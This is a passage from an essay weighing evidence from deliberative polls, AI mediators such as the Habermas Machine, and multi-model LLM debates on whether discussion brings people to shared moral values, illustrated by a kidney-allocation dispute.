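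Ines could also test her own judgement with a small improvement. Suppose she thinks that eight and three are equally good. If they were exactly equal, any slight improvement to one should make it the better choice. If she imagines that three would also spare one patient a week of dialysis and still can't choose, she doesn't regard the two as exactly equal. Perhaps there is a gap because they are too different to compare precisely. But the test can't distinguish a gap from ignorance. A traveller who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier still won't be able to tell after adding a coin to one of them, even though there is a fact about which is heavier.

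In science, new observations have often distinguished between theories that once fitted the evidence equally well. Baumann thinks that ethics may be different. If two moral theories agree about every possible case, no new case can favour one over the other. Showing that the theories must always give the same verdicts would prove that cases can provide no further reason to choose between them. Even then, somebody might still find a better argument that one theory explains the verdicts and the other merely matches them.

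No comparable proof exists for eight and three. To show that there was no right number, someone would have to do what Dworkin demanded and argue for the gap directly, perhaps with a series of cases like Ruth's running from one number to the other. Until someone does, Ines and Omar can justifiably say that they are stuck, but not that the question has no answer. They could sensibly adopt six for a year, write down why each of them still doubts it, and agree to reopen the matter early if anyone brings a reason not already on the list.

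## Evidence from groups of people

Ines and Omar could adopt six for a year and never learn whether more discussion would have changed their minds. Researchers can learn more by studying many groups. Suppose a hundred committees spend a weekend on the same kidney files, and each member privately writes down a number before and after. If the numbers move closer together, the researchers still have to work out why.

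If people were persuaded by reasons, they should have shifted toward the side with the better arguments, even in groups where few began on that side, and shifted further when speakers justified their views well. If they were responding to pressure, they should have shifted toward the majority or whoever sounded most certain, and some should have returned to their original answers once they were home. If neither changed their values, they should have come to agree on the facts and on what the dispute is about, but still ranked the options differently.

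These predictions overlap, because the majority may have the better arguments, and a speaker may sound certain because she is right. A clean test would vary the size of each side and the quality of its arguments separately. None of the experiments described here did that, so their evidence is less direct.

### Two minutes to agree

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments with audiences at TED talks, one with 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and one with 582 in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience heard four stories. In one, two siblings have sex once, in secret and with contraception. In another, parents smother their crying baby because soldiers would otherwise find and kill the whole family. In the other two, a couple end a pregnancy at twenty weeks, and researchers delete an apparently self-aware AI program that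 has asked them not to. People rated how acceptable each action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. Groups of three then had two minutes per story to agree on a number, or to write an X if they couldn't. Only the Buenos Aires audience rated the actions again in private afterwards.

Opinions differed sharply, with 34 to 56 per cent of people choosing either 0 or 10, depending on the story. Even so, groups settled on a number in about 73 per cent of the Buenos Aires discussions. Navajas and colleagues give no overall rate, but the sample sizes in their statistical tests imply this figure. People may underestimate how often such agreement happens. *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020) found that pairs who discussed a moral issue face to face agreed more often than other people expected when they imagined such conversations.

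Groups with evenly spread starting ratings, such as 0, 5 and 10, agreed somewhat more often than groups in which two members started close together, such as 0, 9 and 10. If minorities simply gave in, the second kind of group should agree more easily, since two of its three members already nearly agree. Groups also agreed more often when the person in the middle was confident and those at the extremes were less so. Almost a third of people who rated an action 5 were very confident in that rating. Navajas and colleagues call them "confident grays" and think they acted as mediators. Later experiments gave that role to AI systems.

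This is evidence against simple majority pressure. It is also evidence against averaging, because the middle member influenced the group's number more than an average would allow, even one weighted by confidence. The evidence about evenly spread groups is weak, however. In a control experiment, 98 students rated the stories twice without discussing them, and Navajas and colleagues combined their answers into imaginary groups of three. Answers in the evenly spread groups still moved slightly closer together than answers in the others. The effect of a confident person in the middle did not appear in the imaginary groups, so it probably depends on conversation. But nobody recorded what was said, so the effect could arise because confident moderates gave good arguments or because they sounded sure of themselves.

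The private ratings help to show whether people changed their minds or only compromised. Among people who started at an extreme, 45.5 per cent changed their rating after the discussion, compared with 12.8 per cent of those who had no discussion. In groups that agreed, but not in those that failed to, the final rating of the person at one extreme also depended partly on where the person at the other extreme had started. So some people did change their minds, though others probably did not. On abortion, the standard deviation of the private ratings, a measure of their spread, was 3.9 before the discussions and 4.2 afterwards, while that of the numbers the groups agreed on was 3.5. Groups that never agreed account for part of the spread in private ratings, but some people must have accepted a number for their group that differed from their own rating.

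Agreement sometimes came with more extreme views. The group's average private rating became more extreme in 41.1 per cent of discussions and less extreme in 42.5 per cent, though the moves toward the middle of the scale were larger. The average can become more extreme if members follow the person with the middle rating. A group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, for example, would start with an average of 6.3 and agree on 9.

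### Groups that start on the same side

Psychologists have studied such shifts since the 1960s and call them *group polarisation*. They have found that discussion can make groups more extreme in their attitudes to race, gender equality, punishment and religion. Sunstein later proposed a "law of group polarization", which predicts that people who already lean one way will lean further that way after talking to each other. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the two causes he gives.

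One cause is that people in the group hear more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose six health economists, who all start between seven and nine kidneys, meet without Omar. Each knows a slightly different argument for counting years of life, and none has worked on a dialysis ward. By the end of the meeting, each has heard several new arguments for a high number and hardly any for a low one, and may sensibly move to nine or ten. The other cause is that people compare themselves with their friends and allies and want to keep up with them, so an economist might conform by moving to ten because the others seem so committed.

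Only the second cause involves social pressure. The economists who moved because of the arguments responded to reasons, but they heard reasons from only one side. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that competence alone will bring people together. On Pettit and Smith's account, people re-examine their views when a competent person disagrees with them, but none of the six economists disagrees with the others. If Omar's allies also met separately, they would move toward zero, and the two groups of competent people would end up further apart than they began.

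Researchers use "polarisation" to mean either that one group's average view has become more extreme or that two sides have moved apart. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers on deliberation that found a roughly even split between those reporting more polarisation and those reporting less. The results may differ partly because the papers measured different things and partly because the researchers organised the discussions differently.

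### America in One Room

The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling*, whose design addresses both of Sunstein's causes. Researchers invite a random sample of the public and assign them at random to small groups, so most groups contain people from both sides. Everyone reads a briefing that experts with opposing views have checked. Moderators make sure the groups discuss the arguments on each side, and do not reveal their own opinions. Participants also question panels of experts who disagree with one another. They never vote or try to reach a joint decision. They give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so nobody has to go along with the group.

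In September 2019, 526 American registered voters attended an event of this kind, America in One Room, over a long weekend in Dallas. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and Democrats and Republicans began sharply opposed on 26 of them. The table gives average ratings for one proposal from each of the five areas they discussed, with gaps calculated before rounding.

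| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 | 3.8, 2.3 |
| Commit to a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 | 4.6, 5.0 |
| Fund a bond for every newborn child | 6.8, 3.5 | 2.7, 1.4 | 4.1, 2.2 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9, 1.8 | 7.5, 5.7 | 5.7, 3.9 |
| Rejoin the Iran nuclear agreement | 7.9, 8.5 | 3.1, 4.5 | 4.8, 4.0 |

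The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed, and on 20 proposals the difference between the two groups was too large to attribute to chance. People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, but they moved more than people in the control group who started at the same points.

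The proposal for newborns, known as "baby bonds", is the most revealing. Both parties turned against it, and the gap narrowed because Democratic support, which had started much higher, fell further. Pressure to match the average opinion in the room would have made Republicans more favourable, so it cannot explain their shift. An argument that persuaded people in both parties can, and Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats raised concerns about the cost of several such proposals.

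The argument may not have been a good one, since participants depended on the organisers for much of what they knew, and an expert panel or a briefing can sway people by its authority as well as by its reasons. The news organisation Spotlight PA (2025) found errors in the briefing materials for another poll in Pennsylvania. It also described a group that discussed whether to introduce early voting without considering that the state's existing substitute had caused long queues. Levine, in *the “America in One Room” experiment*, worries that a shift toward moderate opinions might be a bias of the format. The baby bonds result is some evidence against a general bias toward the centre, since Republicans moved further from it.

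#### The Pennsylvania poll

The Pennsylvania event took place in June 2025, with 175 voters and a control group of 502. Participants again changed their minds a great deal, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's summary of the results, *America in One Room* (2025). Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 35 to 69 per cent, with large increases in both parties. Support for requiring photo identification to vote, at first a Republican position, rose from 48 to 57 per cent among Democrats.

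But people who moved in the same direction did not always move closer together. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 41 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 9 to 29 per cent among Republicans, so the gap grew by eight points. Baby bonds again lost support in both parties, but this time support fell further among Republicans, and the gap widened from 25 points to 32. The parties moved in opposite directions on grants for rural hospitals, and the gap grew from six points to 25. The summary gives no figures for changes in the control group, and some of these differences may be due to chance because there were so few participants from each party.

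Participants came to think better of their opponents. Before the weekend, 30 per cent agreed that people who disagreed strongly with them had good reasons for their view, but that there were better reasons against it. Afterwards, 45 per cent agreed. This is close to the attitude Pettit and Smith describe, in which Ines thinks Omar is wrong but still takes him to be responding to reasons. More than half of participants did not take this view even after several days of civil discussion, so we cannot assume that talking is enough to make people adopt the conversational stance.

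#### Ten months later

The researchers questioned the Dallas participants again in July 2020. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average immigration score dropped from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it was back up to 4.01. The average economy score rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the weekend seems to have had about zero lasting effect on participants' policy views. Their warmer feelings toward the other party had largely faded too.

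Social pressure may explain why the participants agreed more during the weekend in Dallas than after they got home, although their answers in Dallas were confidential. They also went home to an exceptionally bitter election campaign. They may have forgotten the arguments, heard only one side's arguments again, or come under pressure from friends in their own party. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that conformity can produce agreement, but here it may have restored disagreement. The follow-up does not show which of these explanations is right.

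The event did have some lasting effects. A year later, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6 per cent of the control group. Participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the weekend made people more politically engaged. Greater engagement may be good for democracy, but it is not evidence that reasoning together brings lasting agreement.

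### Looking for signs of conformity

Any single event may be unusual, so *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 cases of one small group discussing one issue. It tested for three patterns that social pressure might produce: members' opinions becoming more alike, the group's average becoming more extreme, and the average moving toward the initial opinions of the men, the better educated or the better off. None of these happened routinely or strongly. Opinions became very slightly more alike, averages moved slightly toward the middle, and groups moved slightly away from the initial opinions of their more advantaged members.

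So familiar kinds of pressure probably do not explain most of what happens in deliberative polls. Weaker or less regular pressure could still matter. A group might defer to a retired nurse on one issue and to its loudest member on the next, and these effects would not show up as a pattern across thousands of cases.

Together with the earlier studies, these results suggest that the effect of a discussion depends on who takes part and how it is run. People who all lean one way and talk without a moderator tend to become more extreme. The groups of three that Navajas and colleagues studied contained people with different opinions but had no moderator or briefing, and they moved toward the extremes about as often as toward the middle. Groups with mixed membership, moderators, balanced briefings and confidential answers moved slightly toward the middle on average. The comparison is rough, because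 the discussions also differed in length and subject, but it suggests that bringing opponents together is not enough to moderate their opinions, and that somebody has to make sure they hear the arguments on both sides. Reading about the arguments isn't enough either, since Fishkin and colleagues report that people given only the information hardly changed their opinions.

#### Who changes places with whom

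Goyal and colleagues tried a different way of detecting conformity. Suppose four committee members start at two, four, six and eight kidneys and end at four, five, five and a half and six. They have converged but kept the same order, as they would if each had moved partway toward the group. That kind of movement would not explain a change in which the person who started at two ended up above the person who started at eight. Goyal and colleagues measured such switches with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares the order of every pair of people before and after. It equals 1 if every pair keeps its order, and it falls as more pairs switch.

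They applied it to two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta. The 2022 poll, on rules for virtual worlds, had 6,342 respondents in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 respondents. Participants in the discussions changed places more than people in the control groups on 97 per cent of questions in the first poll and 93 per cent in the second. The discussions brought opinions closer together on some questions and drove them further apart on others. In the control groups, opinions consistently moved closer together, even though their members had only answered the same survey twice. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake this convergence for an effect of discussion.

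Goyal and colleagues think that changing places suggests real reconsideration, but conformity could produce it too. For example, one person might start at five and join a group where most people say eight, while another starts at six and joins a group where most say two. If both conform, they will change places without weighing any arguments. The statistic compares people across all the groups, so it cannot rule this out.

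Their study of what people said is more helpful. In 2021, 617 people from American colleges discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 groups. An AI language model rated 6,232 of their statements for how far each supported a proposal, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it added anything new. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and so did members who had said nothing on the subject. Either reasons or social pressure could explain this. But the link was stronger in groups whose members justified their statements better, which reasons explain more naturally than pressure does. Statements that added new information made no comparable difference. Perhaps people often need a good explanation of a point they have already heard more than they need a new one.

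The event had no control group, and nobody assigned good arguments to some groups and bad ones to others. Groups with better speakers may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully their members listened. The event is still the most direct evidence among these studies that the quality of what people say affects how much others change their views.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

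People can make progress without agreeing on an answer. Suppose a committee is choosing between eight, six and three kidneys. Ines ranks them in that order, and Omar ranks them in reverse. A third member likes six best. All three rankings fit a line from three to eight, because each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. A fourth member likes three best, then eight, then six. His ranking doesn't fit the line because he prefers both ends to the middle. Perhaps he thinks the committee should follow one principle or the other, not a mix.

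Rankings like his can make majority voting go in circles. Suppose a third of the members rank the options eight, six, three; another third rank them six, three, eight; and the rest rank them three, eight, six. Then majorities prefer eight to six, six to three, and three to eight. This cannot happen if everyone's ranking fits the same line. In that case, the favourite of the member in the middle beats every other option.

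List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings people's rankings onto one line. They used nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy, and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most people and measured what share it fitted before and after discussion. On average, that share rose by ten percentage points. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell slightly.

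One of the Texas polls shows how this can happen. At the start, 99 of the 146 people with a clear first choice wanted wind or solar power. By the end, only 32 of 206 did, while 96 preferred conservation and 61 preferred fossil fuels. They agreed much less about what to do, but the share of people whose rankings fitted one line rose from 39 to 52 per cent. Perhaps they had come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, and found that they weighed the two differently.

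The share rose by 15 points among people who knew a lot about the issue by the end and by only five among the rest. This is evidence against another explanation, that people copied their rankings from politicians they trusted, because then those who learned most should not have changed more than others. An experiment within the poll in New Haven, Connecticut, also suggests that the discussions caused the change. Half the participants discussed the local airport first, and the other half started with sharing tax revenue between towns. In both halves, most or all of the increase on taxes came during the period when they discussed taxes.

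This is the best support for the prediction that people will come to agree on what divides them but not on how to rank the options. The effect was largest on issues people had thought little about. On the three most familiar issues (the monarchy, the republic and the airport), the average change was close to zero. Ines and Omar are more like people discussing a familiar issue, because they agreed from the start that they were trading years of life against waiting time. Discussion could still help their colleagues see the choice that way, and a vote would then favour the member in the middle. That member's number would be a fair compromise, but Ines and Omar might each still think it wrong.

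### Changed values or changed beliefs

Most of these studies asked people what they thought of a policy, which depends on both their values and what they think the policy would do. In Pennsylvania, support for free tuition at public universities fell from 60 to 46 per cent as participants discussed the cost to the universities and the financial aid that many poorer students already receive. Someone who had favoured free tuition because she wanted to help poor students could stop supporting it for the same reason, without any change in her values. Much of the convergence in deliberative polls may likewise come from changes in what people think policies would do. This convergence is good evidence that people respond to reasons when forming beliefs about policy, but weaker evidence that reasoning would bring agreement between people like Ines and Omar, who already agree on the facts.

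The stories that Navajas and colleagues used come closer to isolating values because they settle many of the facts in advance. Participants don't have to wonder whether the siblings might have a child, or whether the soldiers would have found the family. The story about the AI program leaves more open, since people may disagree about whether it can be afraid. But these discussions lasted two minutes, which is hardly long enough to explain a moral principle, let alone to give one up. The people in Dallas had a whole weekend, but they also learned many facts during it.

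None of these discussions lasted more than a few days, and moral opinions may take much longer to change. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) used a mathematical model to predict that moral positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness will become more common over the years among both liberals and conservatives. Decades of polls can test that prediction, but they cannot show whether each person weighed the arguments or grew up among people who already accepted them.

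Researchers could separate changes in values from changes in beliefs within a single weekend by asking conditional questions before and after the discussion. They could ask the woman who gave up on free tuition whether she would support it if it cost the universities nothing and poor students had no other aid. If she said yes both times, the discussion changed her beliefs. If her answer changed, she probably came to care about different things or to weigh them differently, as Ines or Omar would have to.

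## Evidence from AI systems that debate or mediate

An AI system could put conditional questions like these to millions of people and follow up every answer. Perhaps it could then work out which values they would all share if they thought for long enough. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal of this kind for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would act on those wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

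Yudkowsky assumed that idealised people would agree about enough to give the AI something to do, but they did not have to agree about everything. If ideal reflection left Ines at seven and Omar at four, the AI could still make sure that the committee used all ten kidneys, because both would want that. LessWrong's wiki article *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge among the proposal's main problems, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even superb AI advisers would bring most people to the same values. The idealisation also builds in some agreement, because the idealised people would have grown up together.

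Yudkowsky considered his text obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Nobody can observe people in the conditions he described, but researchers have studied AI systems that help ordinary people agree and systems that argue with one another.

### How the Habermas Machine works

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) opens with a real version of Ines and Omar's problem. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating kidneys took account of both waiting time and expected years of life gained, and critics thought it was unfair to older patients, among others. Public consultations led to a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

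Members of the same team at Google DeepMind had already built an AI mediator that works in minutes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas. If Ines, Omar and three colleagues used it, each would first write a short opinion in private. One language model would then draft many statements that might represent the whole group's views. A second model would predict how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion. The system would then choose a draft by counting the predicted rankings as votes, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

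The members would rank the leading drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The machine would use the criticisms to draft new statements, which the members would also rank. The designers used earlier participants' ratings and rankings to train the machine to find statements that people will endorse. It does not check facts or test whether one member's reasons are better than another's.

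Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, picking one member of each group at random to write a rival statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs with some training and the promise of a bonus, so professionals might have done better. The machine's statements were also longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In a separate experiment, members preferred revisions that took account of their criticisms to revisions that ignored them.

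### Changed minds or agreed wording

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Scores were about eight points higher on average after people used the machine, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions.

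In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their scores did not change. That comparison matters because Goyal and colleagues found that opinions can converge when people merely answer the same survey twice. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that having a good mediator helped, whether human or machine.

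Participants reported no change of view after 60.3 per cent of discussions and a move toward the group's opinion after 30.1 per cent. Yet they chose the final group statement over their own original one as the best expression of their view 66.6 per cent of the time. In at least 26.9 per cent of cases, therefore, a participant reported no change of view but still preferred the group's statement to their own.

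Some of these people may have found that the statement expressed their opinion better than they had. Others may have accepted it as a fair account of a group that still disagreed, which Tessler and colleagues call "settled disagreement". Neither involves a change of values. Other participants did change their positions, and the more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected the rest of the group's initial views. But they were rating policies, so their values may not have changed, as in deliberative polls.

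The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. On average, minorities made up 29 per cent of a group, and their opinions had almost exactly that much weight in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36 per cent. People's own opinions nevertheless tended to shift toward the majority, possibly because the majority had better arguments or because some people conformed.

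A further 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, used the machine to discuss nine questions in separate small groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. If good reasons pull people toward the same views, separate groups should move in the same direction, as they did on prisons. But the same machine wrote the statements for every group, so a bias in it could also have moved them the same way. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved toward whichever side its statements favoured. This makes a simple bias less likely, though the machine could still have put one side's arguments more persuasively.

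### Objections to mediated agreement

People who use the Habermas Machine never speak to one another. Omar's objection would reach Ines only after a program blended it with everyone else's, and she could not ask him what he had seen on the dialysis ward. She would have little occasion to take the conversational stance toward him. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role in it. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating program can produce. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument that Habermas did not think anyone should steer a discussion toward consensus, and that doing so may conflict with the participants' autonomy.

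MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* describes a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different worry, that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it objective and misunderstood the choices behind it. Those choices can involve values. In a predecessor of the machine, the designers tried one rule that counted everyone's preferences equally and another that considered only the most dissatisfied person. A committee that disagreed about how to treat the worst-off patients might also disagree about which rule to use.

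Support for a statement is also a poor measure of its quality. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that teaches students to find consensus by writing policies for AI personas. Students who used a reduced version could revise repeatedly until their statements had as much predicted support as those of students who used the full version, but their statements were worse. Ines and Omar might similarly both support a vague sentence about "balancing fairness and benefit" that doesn't specify how many kidneys the committee should allocate by each rule.

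### Systems that question people or persuade them

An AI can ask people questions without drafting anything for them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy in groups of three. One policy was a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

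By the end, all three sets of people had changed their opinions by roughly three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Those who had used the chatbot made more of that change before the group discussion. During the discussion, the gap between the two most distant opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after the writing and 0.37 after the video. Each reduction is too large to attribute to chance, but the differences between them may be due to chance.

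Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video did. This fits Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer's, and suggests that people reflect better when somebody asks them questions than when they write alone. Li and colleagues also found that the chatbot led to better discussions, mainly in groups whose members disagreed. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, although a second model and a human check of 108 messages supported its scores.

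An AI can also make people's views converge by arguing for a particular position. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes a chatbot designed to move people toward moderate positions on American support for Ukraine. It reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and the effect was still present a month later. The chatbot worked particularly well when people learned something new, so some of them were probably responding to reasons. But because its designer chose in advance which positions it would promote, the result is weak evidence that people would have reached them by their own reasoning. A chatbot with a different task might have moved them toward other positions.

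### Debates between language models

Even with a fast mediator, people need to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf instead. Whether these representatives could find values that people share depends partly on why language models change their positions when they argue.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models debate 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had most divided human commenters. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models that reason at length before answering have since surpassed them. Each model could judge that the poster was at fault, that the poster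 was not at fault, that everyone was, or that nobody was, or it could ask for more information. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

In one format, two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts and explanations. Depending on the pair, they agreed immediately on 53 to 66 per cent of dilemmas and never agreed on 9 to 17 per cent. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on six dilemmas out of 1,000, while Gemini changed its verdict on 412. When GPT-4.1 debated Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 31 and Claude on 282. The quality of the arguments could explain these differences only if GPT-4.1 had the better argument nearly every time.

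In the other format, the models answered in turn. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on nearly 90 per cent of dilemmas when Claude answered first, but on only 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated how much two influences multiplied the odds that a model would give a particular verdict. A multiplier of 1 means no influence.

| Model | It gave the same verdict in the previous round | An earlier speaker gave that verdict in the current round |
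|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict once it had given one, but it readily adopted another model's verdict before giving its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen call the second tendency conformity, although the model might also have been responding to the other model's explanation. The explanations alone do not explain the pattern well, because GPT-4.1 saw Claude's explanations in both formats but usually adopted Claude's verdict in only one.

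#### Whether the models' values converged

Models that agreed on a verdict also gave more similar reasons for it. Another language model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy and empathy. To measure how similar two explanations were, Sachdeva and van Nuenen divided the number of values they shared by the number of distinct values across both. For example, two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, would score 3/7, or about 0.43.

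Models that agreed typically scored between 0.4 and 0.5. When models began by disagreeing and ended in agreement, the score rose by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent when they never agreed. But a model that adopts its opponent's verdict has to justify it, and can easily borrow the justification it has just read. The change in verdict may therefore have caused the change in values. The labels are also rough. When a person labelled 100 of the explanations, their labels scored only 0.53 against the model's.

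Instructions affected the debates too. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but agreed no more often. Agreement dropped when the models were told to win over the other side.

AI agents given opposing values may still disagree after negotiating. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), Chaki, Gourru and Velcin had two agents negotiate over how to divide beds, ventilators and other hospital resources among eight patients. One agent worked from an ethical theory, and in some runs the other was instructed to favour patients by characteristics such as race or age instead of clinical need. After three rounds, the first agent had moderated the second's proposals but had not fully converted it. Agents given an ethical theory also did not consistently choose what the theory recommended.

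### A moderator's proposal

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) designed 160 debates, each between three AI agents. One agent spoke for the person making a decision, one for the person it affected most, and one for a third party. The agents had to name everyone involved, trace the consequences and state what was uncertain before taking a position. They then answered one another and restated their positions.

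For 100 of the debates, which used five scenarios with sharp conflicts, Cooper and Velásquez compared four designs.

| Design | Full agreement | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% | |
| Agents may suggest new actions, and a moderator looks for a synthesis | 9% | A coherent synthesis emerges in 82% of debates |
| Agents see the synthesis and may accept it, ask for changes or reject it | 0% | At least two of the three agree in every debate, and none rejects it outright |
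| Moderator combines the requested changes, and agents vote yes or no | 95.1% | Agents accept in 242 of 246 votes |

In every case, seeing the synthesis produced only partial agreement, because each agent wanted a different change. For example, Ines might accept six kidneys if children went first, and Omar only if nobody waited more than eight years. The moderator then wrote a proposal that met nearly all such requests, and the new voting options did not let the agents ask for anything else. Because the proposal and the voting options changed together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

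Cooper and Velásquez take the votes as evidence that agents revise their positions when someone addresses their objections. But an agent that accepts a proposal after getting what it asked for may not have revised its position, in which case the result is a compromise.

The 95.1 per cent is also a share of only the 82 debates that produced a synthesis. Of the original 100, 78 ended in a unanimous vote. With one of the two models that played the agents, ten debates produced no synthesis, and six of those were about allocating resources in a hospital. When a different company's model moderated using the same agents' statements, all ten hospital debates ended in full agreement, but agreement in a scenario about a self-driving car engineer fell from nine of ten debates to six. The overall rate hardly changed, but the moderator seems to have mattered a good deal in particular disputes.

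The other 60 debates used everyday dilemmas. The agents agreed without a vote in 22 of them and voted unanimously in 35 of the remaining 38.

### From agreement between models to shared human values

The agents in each of Cooper and Velásquez's debates were copies of one model with different roles. Models from different companies are less alike, but they learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways to be helpful. Every pair of the three models gave the same first verdict on more than half of the Reddit posts that most divided people, partly because all three leaned toward clearing the person who posted. Models that agree because they share a leaning provide little independent evidence, like the ten people who learned a rule from one teacher.

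If AI representatives debated people's values, someone would have to decide which one spoke first. With GPT-4.1 and Claude, that choice could determine the outcome of many disputes before either side had answered an objection. Averaging over every possible order would remove the advantage of going first, but the models would still tend to repeat the previous speaker rather than respond to reasons.

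A more basic problem is that the people whose values are in question took no part. Cooper and Velásquez warn that convergence in their procedure is "not stakeholder consent". An agent playing a patient can reproduce what patients in its training data tend to say, but Omar's view comes from his own ten years on a ward. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) shows how much researchers have to decide when they repeat a human group study with AI agents. For example, agents need a written record of the discussion, which people would remember selectively, and they need prompts to do the private thinking that people do unasked. How researchers provide each of these could affect whether the agents agree.

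Simulated discussion may still be useful when a real one would take too many resources. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should then estimate the bargain the affected people would strike. In one version, the AI multiplies everyone's gains over having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose Ines and Omar each give zero points to wasted kidneys and ten points to a division that matches their own number, minus one point for each kidney it is off. At eight, Ines gains ten points and Omar five, so the product is 50. Five and six both give 56, the largest product. The AI could recommend either one, and Ines and Omar might both accept it, but the AI would have found a good compromise between two sets of values, not a set they share.

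### What a better test would measure

The most direct test would compare an AI's predictions about people with what those people later choose. Researchers could ask several hundred people from different countries how they would divide the ten kidneys, and add conditional questions to isolate their values. AI systems from several companies would interview each person and predict the number that person would choose after a long discussion. Some participants would then have that discussion with a mediator and others without one, while a control group would only answer the questions again.

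If the predictions were closer to people's later private answers than people's opening answers were, the systems would have learned something about where people's reasoning leads. If the systems' predictions matched one another but not people's later answers, the systems' shared training would more likely explain the match. This would test predictions about a few days of discussion, but not predictions about people who knew far more and thought far faster, because no such people exist.

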